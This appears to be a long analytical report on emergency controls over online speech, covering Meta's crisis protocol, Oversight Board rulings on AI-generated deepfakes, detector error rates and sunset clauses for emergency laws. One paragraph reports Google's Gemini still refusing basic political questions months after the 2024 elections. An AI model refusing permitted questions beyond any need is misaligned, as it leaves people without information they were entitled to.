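Ofcom's code leaves each platform to decide when a crisis has begun. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has made such decisions worldwide since 2022 under its own Crisis Policy Protocol, which it has never published in full. Much of what outsiders know about the protocol comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on individual posts. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on those posts, but it can reject the Board's policy recommendations.

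| | Crisis Policy Protocol | "High Risk AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk of imminent harm, with no fixed test | A high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter |
| Who decides | Meta | Meta's in-house policy staff |
| Content covered | Anything under Meta's ordinary rules, which it can tighten | Realistic AI-made images, video and audio |
| Route of appeal | None against activation; decisions on posts can go to Meta and then the Board | Meta, then the Board |
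| End | No published limit | None |
| What remains | Detection software trained during the crisis | The post, with a notice |

### How Meta activates the protocol

The Board called for a crisis policy in its decision on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta then consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as conflict prevention and humanitarian response. *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2022), Meta's public page on the resulting policy, is a few paragraphs long and mentions "specific policy and product actions" without listing them or the conditions for using them.

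When the Board asked for a proper policy page, Meta (2023) declined. It argued that the protocol only guides staff in choosing among existing policies, so presenting it as a separate policy could confuse people. This reason is weak because the choice of policies can change what users may post. During the British riots of August 2024, for example, Meta removed any call to bring weapons anywhere in the country.

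That rule came from a measure called a Temporary High-Risk Location, which allows extra restrictions and closer monitoring in a named place. Meta can also switch off product features, limit how fast people send messages, and reduce the distribution of content. For the most serious events, it can bring engineers, analysts and policy staff together in a temporary operations centre.

Meta has a list of conditions that may lead it to activate the protocol. In its *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), Meta describes some of the signals its operations staff check under a related framework. Staff look for a rise in reports from users or regulators, and ask whether the usual detection tools can follow the trend and whether normal enforcement is fast and accurate enough.

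This approach was too slow in Britain, according to the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025). The riots began on 30 July, and Meta gave the country high-risk status on 6 August, a day before they ended. By then, users had published the three posts in the case. One called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. The other two used images that were probably AI-generated. One showed a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men, with a time and place for a gathering in Newcastle below. Users reported all three, but only automated systems assessed the reports, and the posts stayed up. The Board ruled that all three should have come down.

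The Board also asked Meta to define core criteria that would activate the protocol immediately. Meta agreed only to assess whether this was feasible. Fixed criteria would make the response faster, and if Meta published them, outsiders could check whether it treats similar crises alike.

### Israel's long designation

Britain's high-risk status lasted two weeks. Meta designated Israel under the protocol after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the designation was still in force twenty months later, when the war with Iran began in June 2025. The comparison is rough because high-risk status is not the same as designation under the protocol. The long designation is also not in itself evidence of abuse, since there was fighting in Gaza for most of that time.

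The concern is that nothing in Meta's public rules requires its crisis measures to end. Meta publishes no maximum period and needs nobody's approval to continue, whereas the European Commission can act under Article 36 for at most six months and Ofcom expects a review after 90 days. A crisis plan for platforms from the National Democratic Institute in Washington recommends that companies define criteria for ending their measures and regularly reassess whether they still need them.

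Some effects of a crisis designation can outlast it. Meta told the Board in 2023 that special measures may still be necessary after an operations centre closes. It also said that these centres gather training data for classifiers, the software that sorts posts automatically, and that it uses these classifiers during and after the crisis. This may improve moderation in languages where Meta had few tools. But a classifier trained on wartime judgements about dangerous speech may keep applying them in peacetime, and users would not know that an emergency rule was still in effect.

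Crisis measures can also relax rules. Meta restricts users from sharing official communications from organisations it classifies as dangerous, even if a message could help civilians stay safe. The Board asked Meta for a crisis measure that could suspend such restrictions, with each use announced publicly. As of June 2026, Meta was still assessing the idea, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*.

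### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted a 23-second video of ruined buildings and smoke with the on-screen text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers, but the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. Missiles were falling on Haifa around that time, but this footage was AI-generated. Unrealistic white birds flew through it, and AFP's fact-checkers identified a very similar TikTok video as fake. The post received more than 700,000 views.

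The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes how the video got past every check. Six users reported it nine times in total, but Meta's systems never gave it high enough priority for human review. A classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it because Meta flags more posts than they can handle. Meta had activated its crisis protocol for both Israel and Iran, but this did not change its automated moderation.

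One of the six users appealed to the Board, complaining that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" on its platform. The user gave no clear sign of knowing that the video was fake. Meta's policy staff first examined the video after the Board took the case, and decided it was too late for a label to be useful. Meta explained in *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) that it removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and that this video did not qualify.

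The Board then asked who was behind the page. Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, for reasons that included using a false identity and artificially boosting engagement. This took down the video along with the page, which had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a Meta scheme that lets viewers pay creators. When the Board ruled on 10 March 2026 that the post should have carried a "High Risk AI" label, the post had already been removed.

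### Why the Board chose a label

The Board applied the three-part test, which binds states, because Meta has committed to respecting human rights. It held that preventing people from being misled is not by itself a legitimate reason to restrict speech. Preventing imminent violence is a legitimate reason, but the Board thought the video was unlikely to cause any. The fake probably added to the distress of people who believed it, but there was no sign that it would lead Israeli civilians to attack anyone or influence their government's response. A fake evacuation order for Haifa might well have met the standard for removal.

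A label was justified because the page had presented the video as live footage while people in danger were looking for reliable news. Some members wanted Meta to demote the video as well, arguing that such fakes can do serious damage without causing immediate violence, for instance by burying the information people need to hold governments to account. Meta's label does not reduce a post's distribution, though users who try to share it may see a warning.

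The Board was more critical of how Meta applies its labels. Meta automatically applies the milder "AI Info" label only to still images whose files contain data left by an AI tool. For video, it mostly relies on uploaders to disclose that they used AI, which someone trying to deceive people will not do. Only in-house staff can apply the two "High Risk" labels. Weeks after the Haifa post, the Board found several versions of the video on Meta's platforms, none of them labelled.

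### Meta's answers

Meta responded to the Board's seven recommendations on 8 May 2026.

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Look for dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners | Already does this |
| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Explain the penalties for failing to disclose AI use | Assessing feasibility |
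| Show users Content Credentials, a standard record of how a file was made and edited | Partly accepted |
| Invest in better detection tools | Partly accepted |
| Add provenance data and invisible watermarks to the output of Meta's own AI tools | Partly accepted |
| Apply "High Risk" labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |

The first answer is hard to reconcile with the case. Meta had defended leaving the video up partly by pointing out that no partner had warned it of harm. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board's co-chair, Mansour, explains that Meta was referring to lists of harmful claims that its staff and outside experts prepare before critical events. Such lists may work for an election, but they are less useful in a war that only a few governments expected. Mansour adds that a growing number of partners complain that Meta does not respond to them.

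The Board can correct Meta's handling of a single post, but it cannot make Meta change the system that missed it. By Mansour's count, Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations fully or in part since 2021, but a few have been under assessment for more than two years. WITNESS, a human rights group that advised the Board on the case, warned that Meta had failed to act meaningfully on an earlier decision about sexual deepfakes.

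### The September 2026 decisions

On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove two more deepfakes, neither connected with a war. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* concerns a video in which a Scottish Labour councillor appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor and another user reported the video, but again no human reviewed the reports.

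A majority of the Board ordered the video's removal as hate speech, because it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. A minority argued that it attacked the councillor's supposed views and deserved the stronger protection given to political speech. The Board also considered the video as misinformation alone. On that basis, the majority would have applied the "High Risk AI" label, and one minority preferred the milder label. Another minority would have removed the video, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice, which shows how a company's neglect of milder measures can strengthen the case for removal.

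The other video mocked a young Muslim woman who campaigns for better menstrual health education, according to *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026). It belonged to a series of fakes, some of which had tens of millions of views. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video as bullying. In both cases, the removal was based on a harm that Meta's rules already prohibited, regardless of how the video was made.

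The Board called Meta's safeguards against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and issued twelve recommendations across the two cases. It now wants "High Risk" posts ranked lower in users' feeds, which only some members had supported in the Haifa case. Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that the Board also asked Meta to prioritise AI content when users flag it. With that change, a reviewer might have seen the Haifa video.

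### Why automatic removal would delete mostly real posts

Human review failed in all these cases, but letting software detect and delete AI fakes could remove more authentic posts than fake ones. Suppose users publish a million posts during a war and 2% of them are synthetic. A detector that catches 95% of the synthetic posts and wrongly flags 5% of the authentic ones would flag 19,000 synthetic posts and 49,000 authentic ones.

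| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Authentic | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 68,000 | 932,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 19,000 of the 68,000 flagged posts, about 28%, are synthetic. The detector wrongly flags a relatively small share of authentic posts, but there are 49 times as many authentic posts as synthetic ones. If the platform deleted everything the detector flagged, it would remove more than two authentic posts for every synthetic one.

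The result depends heavily on how common fakes are. If 20% of the posts were synthetic, about 83% of the flags would be correct. At 2%, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 460 authentic posts if 90% of its flags were to be correct. Detectors may do worse in wartime than in laboratory tests, because people often film attacks at night with shaky phones, and apps compress the video each time someone forwards it.

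Even a correct flag shows only that software made or altered the post. Many of the 19,000 could be satire, illustrations or openly labelled AI art. The detector also could not identify old footage presented as new, because the footage is authentic.

A flag is therefore a good reason for a person to look at a post, but not for software to delete it. At thirty seconds a post, about 70 reviewers could check all 68,000 in a day, and they could start with the posts that are spreading fastest. The platform could briefly slow the spread of a flagged post until someone reviews it, since this is easy to reverse. A 2022 declaration published in Access Now's *Regulating digital platforms* asks companies to have a human check every automated moderation result in languages other than English.

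Automatic labels are safer than deletion but can still do harm. If the platform attached an "AI-generated" label to all 68,000 posts, it would wrongly cast doubt on 49,000 authentic ones. Anyone embarrassed by a genuine video of an air strike could cite the platform's label as proof that it was fake, which would add to the liar's dividend. Provenance data avoids most of these false alarms because it comes from the tool that made the file. But users can strip it out, and some AI tools never add it.

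### Rules at X and at AI companies

X's March 2026 rule on undisclosed AI war videos suspends payments to the creators but leaves the videos online, so a mistake does much less harm than a wrongful deletion would. The rule also targets the financial motive that Meta missed with the Haifa page. But it has no effect on accounts that do not earn money from X, including many state propagandists, and AFP still found AI fakes of the war spreading on X afterwards. Nor does it cover the old images and video game footage passed off as missile strikes, which Chopra (2026) described alongside AI-generated scenes in a report on the first days of the war.

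AI developers mostly rely on usage policies that restrict deceptive uses of their models at all times. They have no well-known equivalent of Meta's protocol, with stricter rules that take effect when a war starts. The closest precedent is Google's restriction on what its Gemini chatbot would answer about the many elections of 2024. In March 2025, four months after the American presidential election, Gemini was still refusing to answer some basic political questions. The restriction was cautious and probably did little damage, but it outlasted the elections that justified it. Refusing to answer does a company almost no harm, so the company has little reason to notice when a restriction is no longer needed.

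### Requests without a legal order

Governments can also influence how a company applies its own rules. During the 2026 war with Iran, Israel asked Meta to take down posts that mourned Iran's supreme leader, supported Iranian attacks or showed missile impacts, according to The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026). In some of the requests, Israel claimed that a post broke Meta's rules rather than Israeli law.

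Officials can use Meta's rules to get posts removed because the rules are broad. Meta classifies Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a dangerous organisation and bans many kinds of praise for it, but has no such ban on praising the American or Israeli armed forces. An official who wants a post supporting an Iranian attack removed can therefore report it under that rule. If Meta agrees, it removes the post as an ordinary violation, and the official gets the result without a court, a statute or a legal order that the user could challenge. Byron Price's voluntary press code of 1942 also worked without orders, but the editors who followed it knew that the government was asking.

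Meta replied that anyone can report a post and that it judges every report by its own policies. This is a reasonable defence of individual removals, since a police officer who reports a call to burn down a hotel is helping to enforce a sensible rule, but it is less convincing as a description of the whole system. Israel's State Attorney's Office put Meta's compliance rate at 92% in 2023, which could mean that the requests were accurate or that Meta barely checked them. Israeli officials had reused wording about the October 2023 Hamas attack in requests about Iran, which suggested to Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, that they did not expect careful review.

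Meta sometimes refuses government requests. A source told The Intercept that Israel had lobbied for a general ban on images of war damage in its territory, similar to its military censor's restrictions, and that Meta had so far declined. If Meta had agreed, people worldwide would have been subject to a rule that Israel could impose by law only within its jurisdiction.

### *Murthy v. Missouri* and the JAWBONE Act

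The First Amendment allows American officials to urge a company to remove a post but forbids them to threaten it into doing so. Masnick (2026), in *Jawboning stories*, gives the example of a sheriff in Illinois who wrote to credit card companies on official letterhead, demanding that they stop serving the classified advertising site Backpage. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the letters were threats, because the sheriff hinted at prosecution and asked each company for a contact person.

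In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case six to three without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown an injury that a court could trace to the officials and remedy. Platforms had their own reasons to restrict such posts and had started doing so before many of their contacts with the officials. The three dissenting justices thought that one of the users had standing and that the White House had probably coerced Facebook.

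The ruling leaves users with the difficult task of proving that a company removed a post because an official asked. A company that already has a rule against that type of post can always say it would have removed the post anyway, and this may be true. The broader the company's crisis rules are, the harder the user's case is to prove.

Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, responded in June 2026 with a bill, the JAWBONE Act. The act would forbid federal officials to coerce, or try to coerce, broadcasters, online platforms and AI providers into acting on content. Victims could sue directly and ask for limited evidence from the government early in the case. A lawsuit could continue after the official left office, and agencies would have to disclose some of their communications with companies. Masnick considers most of the bill sound, but he rejects Cruz's claim that the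 Biden administration coerced platforms and expects the evidence rules to attract some baseless lawsuits.

Including AI providers matters because an official could press a developer to make its model refuse a subject, and users would see only the refusal. The bill would not apply to foreign governments, so it would not affect Israel's requests to Meta. Its ban would also not cover a polite message from an American agency telling a company that a post breaks the company's rules, because the message contains no threat. For requests like that, the duty to disclose would probably help users more than the ban.

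## What makes emergency controls expire

Meta can keep a crisis designation in place indefinitely without anyone else's agreement. Byron Price and President Truman had nearly as much discretion in 1945, yet the Office of Censorship closed three months after Japan's surrender. The table compares the planned and actual endings in all nine cases, with separate rows for controls that ended differently within the same case.

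| Control | Stated end | Actual end | Who could extend it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US speech controls, 1917 | No date; the offences applied only in wartime | Creel's committee 1919, Sedition Act 1921 | President and Congress | Espionage Act, power over mailing permits |
| US press codes, 1942 | None | August 1945 | The president | Nothing from the codes |
| British wartime controls | One year at a time, under the parent act | Censorship ended August 1945; the speech regulations never became peacetime law | Parliament | The defence notice committee, which predates the war |
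| Israel's military censor | None | Still in force | Needs no extension | The whole system |
| Israel's broadcaster law | 31 July 2024, or the end of the emergency if earlier | Now due to end on 31 December 2027 | The Knesset | The law, without its link to an emergency |
| Hungary's state of danger | None in 2020 | June 2020, then May 2026 | The government, backed by parliament | The scaremongering offence, many former decrees |
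| Ukraine's martial law | 30 days, later usually 90 | Extended for the eighteenth time in January 2026 | President and parliament | Some offences have no end date |
| South Korea's decree | None | About six hours | The president, unless most Assembly members objected | Nothing |
| India's blocking powers | None | Still in force | Need no extension | Blocks, the Sahyog portal, the three-hour deadline |
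| Gulf speech laws | None | Prosecutions continued after the April ceasefire | Rulers and security officials | Kuwait's decree-laws, older false-news offences |
| EU ban on RT and Sputnik | 31 July 2022 | Extended in December 2025 to 31 July 2026 | The Council, unanimously | A longer list of outlets |
| Britain's crisis protocol | The company decides; review by day 90 | Too recent to judge | The company | Possibly stricter filters |
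| Meta's crisis measures | None published | Two weeks in Britain, over twenty months in Israel | Meta | Classifiers trained during the crisis |

Of these controls, only Hungary's state of danger ended because it reached its expiry date. It lapsed in May 2026, after voters had removed the party that kept renewing it. The American press codes ended because the people running them wanted to stop, and South Korea's decree ended because the president's opponents controlled the Assembly.

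### Agencies, powers, offences and technical systems

An agency is the easiest emergency control to end because it needs staff and a budget, and outsiders notice when it closes. A legal power costs almost nothing to keep, and officials can use it again decades later, as they did with the US Post Office's authority over mailing permits. Orders can also outlast the events that prompted them, as when X blocked Reuters in India two months after the ceasefire with Pakistan.

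A criminal offence can go unused for years and still discourage people from speaking. Repealing it may not help those already convicted. Eugene Debs stayed in prison for nine months after Congress repealed the Sedition Act.

Technical systems are the hardest controls to end because usually no statute mentions them. A classifier trained on wartime moderation decisions stores what it learned in its numerical weights, and deleting the training data does not change them. The operator has to withdraw the model or retrain it without the wartime examples.

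### The ratchet dispute

The American economist Robert Higgs argues that emergency powers work like a ratchet. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009), he divides a crisis into five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. Government shrinks in the fourth phase, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis.

Higgs argues that emergency programmes persist mainly because people fight harder to keep a benefit than to obtain it. A programme creates officials, legislators and private contractors who would lose something if it closed, while the public's gain from closing it is spread thinly. Those who benefit may look for a new mission for the programme. The Emergency Fleet Corporation, for example, built American merchant ships to carry supplies to Europe in the First World War, then turned itself into a government-owned shipping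 line. Higgs also ranks what a crisis can leave behind by how useful it is to people who want to expand government. New staff are the least useful, followed by policies, agencies, statutes and, most useful, court decisions.

Higgs adds that governments often watch or silence their critics during a crisis, which makes it look as if nobody opposes the emergency measures. Speech controls are therefore unusually dangerous, because they can weaken the opposition that might otherwise end the other emergency powers too. But he thinks the ratchet depends on a public that sees government as the first place to turn in an emergency.

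The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2003) reject the ratchet theory in *Accommodating Emergencies*, which criticises the view that courts should enforce constitutional rights as strictly in emergencies as in normal times. They argue that the ratchet lacks a convincing mechanism. If fear and danger shifted the balance towards security, the balance should shift back when they fade, unless something specific prevents it. They also question whether a lasting increase in state power would necessarily be bad, since a government may keep a measure because it worked. And they consider the opposite ratchet, in which emergencies leave behind stronger civil liberties.

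In *Emergencies and political change*, a reply to the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule (2004) suggested that public support for more security may come from "a simple recalculation of costs" rather than panic. They accepted that emergencies widen what is politically possible, but stressed that good reforms can follow. Vermeule (2008) accepted that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asked whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

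### How well each view fits

American censorship during the two world wars fits Posner and Vermeule's argument better. The Post Office acted against far fewer publications in the second war than in the first, and the Supreme Court later gave political advocacy much stronger protection. Britain also dropped its wartime speech offences. Neither country became steadily more censorious, as we would expect if every crisis left government with tighter control of speech.

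Higgs is more convincing about the laws themselves. Parts of the 1917 Espionage Act, Hungary's scaremongering offence and Palestine's 1945 censorship regulations all outlived the circumstances that produced them. His explanation only partly fits these cases, since no contractor made money from a dormant American speech offence. A simpler reason is that laws stay in force without a vote, and legislators would rather spend their time on something other than repealing them. Posner and Vermeule's prediction that the old balance will return therefore fits how often officials use a power better than whether the power remains law.

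Automated monitoring may make Higgs's own explanation more relevant to controls on speech. Price had few permanent staff to protect and wanted to return to journalism. The Emirati media authority's new narrative department will use software, and its employees and suppliers will have an interest in finding more work.

Research across countries gives some support to Higgs. Political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75% more likely under a state of emergency. Emergencies may not have caused all of that decline, because leaders who already want to weaken democracy may be quicker to declare them, and a war or economic collapse can damage democracy by itself. The study measured democracy as a whole, so it doesn't show how often speech restrictions survive.

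The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. They suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their finding casts doubt on the assumption that deferring to the executive makes people safer, though natural disasters may be a poor guide to wars.

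### Sunset clauses in the United States, France and Britain

A sunset clause reverses the advantage that existing laws have, because legislators must act to keep the law. Its record is mixed.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave sixteen surveillance provisions an end date of 31 December 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. It kept renewing the other two, along with a related provision from 2004. One of these, section 215, let investigators obtain business records. In 2013 the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress banned that bulk collection in 2015 but renewed the three provisions. They lapsed in March 2020, though investigators could still use them in cases that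 had begun earlier.

The end date gave opponents an occasion to act on Snowden's disclosures, which had been missing from the earlier debates. A fixed date is much less useful if legislators have learned nothing new since passing the law.

France declared a state of emergency during the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. Parliament extended it six times, until 1 November 2017. The first extension removed an old power to control the press but let the interior minister block websites that incited or glorified terrorism. Two days before the emergency ended, a new law brought modified versions of several other emergency powers into ordinary law, including home searches (now requiring a judge's approval), restrictions on individuals' movements and the closure of places of worship. These provisions were due to expire in 2020, but parliament extended them and made them permanent in 2021.

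Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired after two years, and the government had dropped some of them earlier. The House of Commons had to vote on the powers every six months. It voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, then renewed them without a recorded vote that October. But ministers had issued most of the lockdown rules under a 1984 public health act, which the sunset clause did not cover, so the Coronavirus Act's expiry left the main legal basis for lockdowns in place.

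### The arithmetic of renewal

Frequent votes can give a false sense of security. Suppose a law lasts six months at a time, and each renewal has a 95% chance of passing. Let E be the number of terms the law can expect to last. It always gets its first term, and with probability 0.95 it is then in the same position as at the start:

E = 1 + 0.95E, so E = 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

If a law must be renewed every six months and each renewal has a 95% chance of passing, the law would last an average of twenty terms, or ten years. Some laws would end much sooner. The chance of passing twenty renewals in a row, and so lasting more than ten years, is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

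| Chance that each renewal passes | Expected terms | Expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 year |
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 years |
| 95% | 20 | 10 years |
| 99% | 100 | 50 years |

Voting more often helps only if legislators still seriously consider ending the law each time. If they vote every three months instead of every six, but the chance of rejection at each vote falls from 5% to 2.5% because renewal has become routine, the law will still last ten years on average. A cap on renewals is more reliable. With six-month terms and at most four renewals, the law cannot last longer than 30 months, however willing legislators are to extend it.

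The formula assumes that the chance of renewal stays the same and that each vote is independent of the last, which is rarely true. Elections, ceasefires and scandals can change that chance suddenly. A run of renewals is also weak evidence that a law will last forever. The EU's broadcasting ban had been renewed eight times by December 2025, but a measure with a 95% chance of renewal at each vote would get through eight votes about two times in three.

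### Ackerman's rising majorities

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, proposes requiring larger majorities as an emergency continues. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. After that, the government would need a 60% majority for the next two months, 70% for the following two, and 80% for every later extension.

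Ackerman expects the 80% level to end most emergencies, because modern societies are too divided to sustain that much agreement unless attacks continue. The rule should also restrain the government earlier, because a president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers cautiously. Politicians who supported the emergency at first can later oppose it without looking weak, since they can point to their earlier votes.

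Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees so that the government could not control what legislators know. These committees would have immediate access to all documents and would report to the legislature before each vote. After the emergency, an inquiry led by the opposition would have a year to publish its findings.

His main concern was detention after terrorist attacks, and he would not let emergency powers include censorship, so he would probably have rejected Israel's broadcaster law. The law is still a good test of his percentages because the Knesset renewed it repeatedly. The table uses vote counts from The Khyber Mail, JNS and The Times of Israel. It leaves out the second extension, of November 2024, which would have needed 70% under his proposal.

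| Renewal | For and against | Threshold | Share of votes cast | Share of all 120 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 (first) | 26–8 | 60% | 76.5%: passes | 21.7%: fails |
| May 2025 (third) | 16–2 | 80% | 88.9%: passes | 13.3%: fails |
| December 2025 (fourth) | 22–10 | 80% | 68.8%: fails | 18.3%: fails |

When approval is measured as a share of votes cast, the vote with the lowest turnout has the highest approval. In May 2025, 16 votes in favor were enough to clear the 80% threshold, but three more votes against would have lowered the share to 76% and defeated the renewal. If the threshold had been a share of all members, the law would have needed 72 votes in July 2024, 46 more than it received. Too few members voted that day to reach even an ordinary majority of all members, which is 61 votes.

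Whether the required percentage is of all members or only of those voting therefore matters more here than how the percentage rises. Ackerman does not specify which he means, but he praises South Africa, whose constitution counts all members. According to the text on Acts Online, the first extension of a state of emergency there needs a majority of the National Assembly's members, and each later one needs 60% of them. A member's absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against the extension.

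More Israeli members would probably have attended if the law had depended on their votes. But Netanyahu's coalition began the parliamentary term with 64 seats, so it would still have needed opposition votes to reach 72. Even the original law, which passed with 71 votes at the height of the war, would have fallen one vote short.

Turnout was also low for other emergency extensions. Members extended Israel's state of emergency to December 2025 by 29 votes to 7 (The Times of Israel, *Knesset votes to extend state of emergency for another year*). They extended the security services' power to break into private security cameras by 13 to 4 (The Times of Israel, *MKs pass bill extending IDF, Shin Bet’s authority to hack into civilian*). Far more members voted on a permanent version of the broadcaster law, which passed its preliminary reading by 51 to 36 (The Times of Israel, *Knesset moves toward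 making ‘Al Jazeera Law’ permanent, allowing blocking of broadcasts*). Legislators seem to care about creating a permanent power but not about extending a temporary one, even though repeated extensions can have much the same result.

A high threshold also does little against a dominant party. Ackerman noted that Hungary's constitution then required a two-thirds majority to declare an emergency. Orbán's party and its ally later won that many seats. The 70% step would have been the first to give the opposition a veto, and only if every member was counted.

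### What an effective clause needs

**A link to the emergency.** An emergency law should end when the emergency does, even if its expiry date is months away. When the Knesset removed this link from Israel's broadcaster law, Communications Minister Shlomo Karhi said that members had "finalized it independently of the state of emergency", The Times of Israel reported. The effect showed in October 2026, when a district court approved restrictions on Al Jazeera and Al Mayadeen for the thirteenth time. According to פרסיקו (2026), in *המחוזי אישר בפעם ה-13 הגבלת שידורי אל-ג'זירה ואל-מיאדין*, the judge relied on material that only the state had presented and held that it didn't matter whether the war had stopped.

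Whether an emergency still exists is partly a question of fact, which someone other than the government can examine. *Holmes on Emergencies* finds this idea in the opinions of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. After the First World War, he wrote the decision upholding emergency rent control in Washington. He later wrote a decision against it, reasoning that a law that depends on an emergency may stop being valid when the facts change.

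The Knesset's July 2024 amendment is a single sentence that replaces one date with another. In a committee discussion of the next extension, a speaker said that time pressure was forcing a compromise on the process, though not on its quality, according to Knesset minutes. A better clause would require fresh evidence for each renewal. Some weeks before the vote, the government would have to report how many orders it had issued, what harm each type of content had caused, and which milder measures it had tried. If the report did not arrive, the renewal would fail automatically. Legislators should also vote on speech controls separately from the rest of an emergency package, which neither Ukraine's parliament nor the EU's Council does.

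A cap on renewals helps emergency controls expire. The EU's Article 36 allows one extension, for a total of six months. A cap should also cover new declarations about the same events, because otherwise the government can let an emergency lapse and declare another a few days later. Ackerman deals with this by having the required majority rise in two-month steps during an emergency and fall in the same steps after it ends.

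A sunset clause should cover everything the emergency power created. Hungary's scaremongering offence outlasted the act that created it. The clause should therefore name each offence, and end pending prosecutions unless the conduct is also a crime under ordinary law. Blocking and takedown orders should lapse on the same day, so that officials have to use another law to justify any order they want to keep.

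The clause should also require agencies and platforms to delete lists of suspect users and withdraw filters built for the crisis, and an outside auditor to check that they have. But they should preserve the record of what was removed and why, because courts, researchers and people who lost posts will need it. Removed content may also be evidence, such as a video of a war crime. An independent archive with restricted access could hold this material while keeping it out of moderation and policing.

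None of these rules is secure in an ordinary statute, because a majority that wants to keep the power can usually amend them, as the Knesset did. South Africa's limits are stronger because they are in the constitution. Where constitutional limits are impossible, a statutory clause still forces the government to remove a safeguard in public, which is more embarrassing than letting a law continue unnoticed.

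### When a fixed end comes too early

Poland's constitution limits a state of emergency to 90 days, with one extension of up to 60 days. Ackerman objected that this rule ends emergency powers "regardless of real-world conditions" and invites officials to break the law if the danger continues.

Poland's government reached this limit after it declared an emergency along the border with Belarus in 2021 and kept journalists out of the area. The emergency had to end after its one permitted extension. Just before it did, parliament changed the ordinary law on border protection, and the interior minister used that law to keep the area closed and reporting restricted for another seven months.

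Ackerman's 80 per cent rule could also end an emergency too soon. In Ukraine's 450-seat parliament, it would require 360 votes, but many seats are vacant, partly because nobody could hold elections in occupied territory. Extensions of martial law have often passed with 300 to 350 votes, so under this rule they would have failed while Russian missiles were still hitting Ukrainian cities. Counting only sitting members, around 400, would be more sensible and would lower the threshold to about 320.

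There are good reasons not to put a rigid time limit on every wartime power, but speech controls are different. Parliament can let a ban on false news expire while keeping air defences, curfews and evacuation powers. It can also write into ordinary law the narrow rules it will always need, such as a ban on counterfeit evacuation alerts. A short delay on strike footage, like Ukraine's, can safely stay in force until the fighting ends.

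If a speech control ends too early, the mistake is usually easy to correct. South Korea's Assembly voted down martial law in one night, so most parliaments should be able to pass a new restriction within days if new evidence justifies it. A control that lasts too long is harder to correct, because it may silence the people who would explain why it should end.

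## Who may decide and who can overrule

An expiry date limits how long a wrong decision lasts, but in a flood or an air raid even a few hours can be too long. So it also matters who may take a post down and who can put it back. Supporters of fast state action point out that false safety information can kill. Opponents say no government should be allowed to judge the truth of claims about itself. Others accept narrow controls if the decision-maker is independent and somebody can quickly reverse a mistake.

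### Acting fast to protect the public

In January 2024 Justice Neela Gokhale of the Bombay High Court voted to uphold India's fact-check unit, which was to identify false claims about the central government. According to ILMS Academy (2024), she reasoned that the right to take part in a democracy is meaningless if people lack authentic information and are misled by malicious falsehoods. *Judgment Matrix of Kunal Kamra* (Gupta, 2024) records that she thought "fake", "false" and "misleading" had clear ordinary meanings. She also suggested that a platform could attach a disclaimer to a post.

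Gokhale was defending a permanent rule. In an emergency, supporters of fast action can add that people die when action is delayed. Ofcom argues that a company without a crisis plan may lose time working out what is happening and assembling staff. Schwieter reports in *Online crisis protocols* that supporters of the EU's crisis tools see them as a backstop for fundamental rights, for example when they are used to display verified information prominently. France's Council of State accepted part of the argument when it reviewed the 2024 TikTok ban in New Caledonia. According to its *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access*, TikTok's algorithms had helped the riots spread rapidly, and the prime minister could suspend the service while no milder technical measure was available.

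The case for letting officials remove dangerous fakes quickly is weaker if most viewers have already seen a fake by the time officials remove it, or if an official correction reaches the same people just as quickly. Platforms could settle much of this by publishing hourly view counts for removed posts. Evidence that officials often misjudge posts in the first hours of a disaster would also weaken the case for fast removal.

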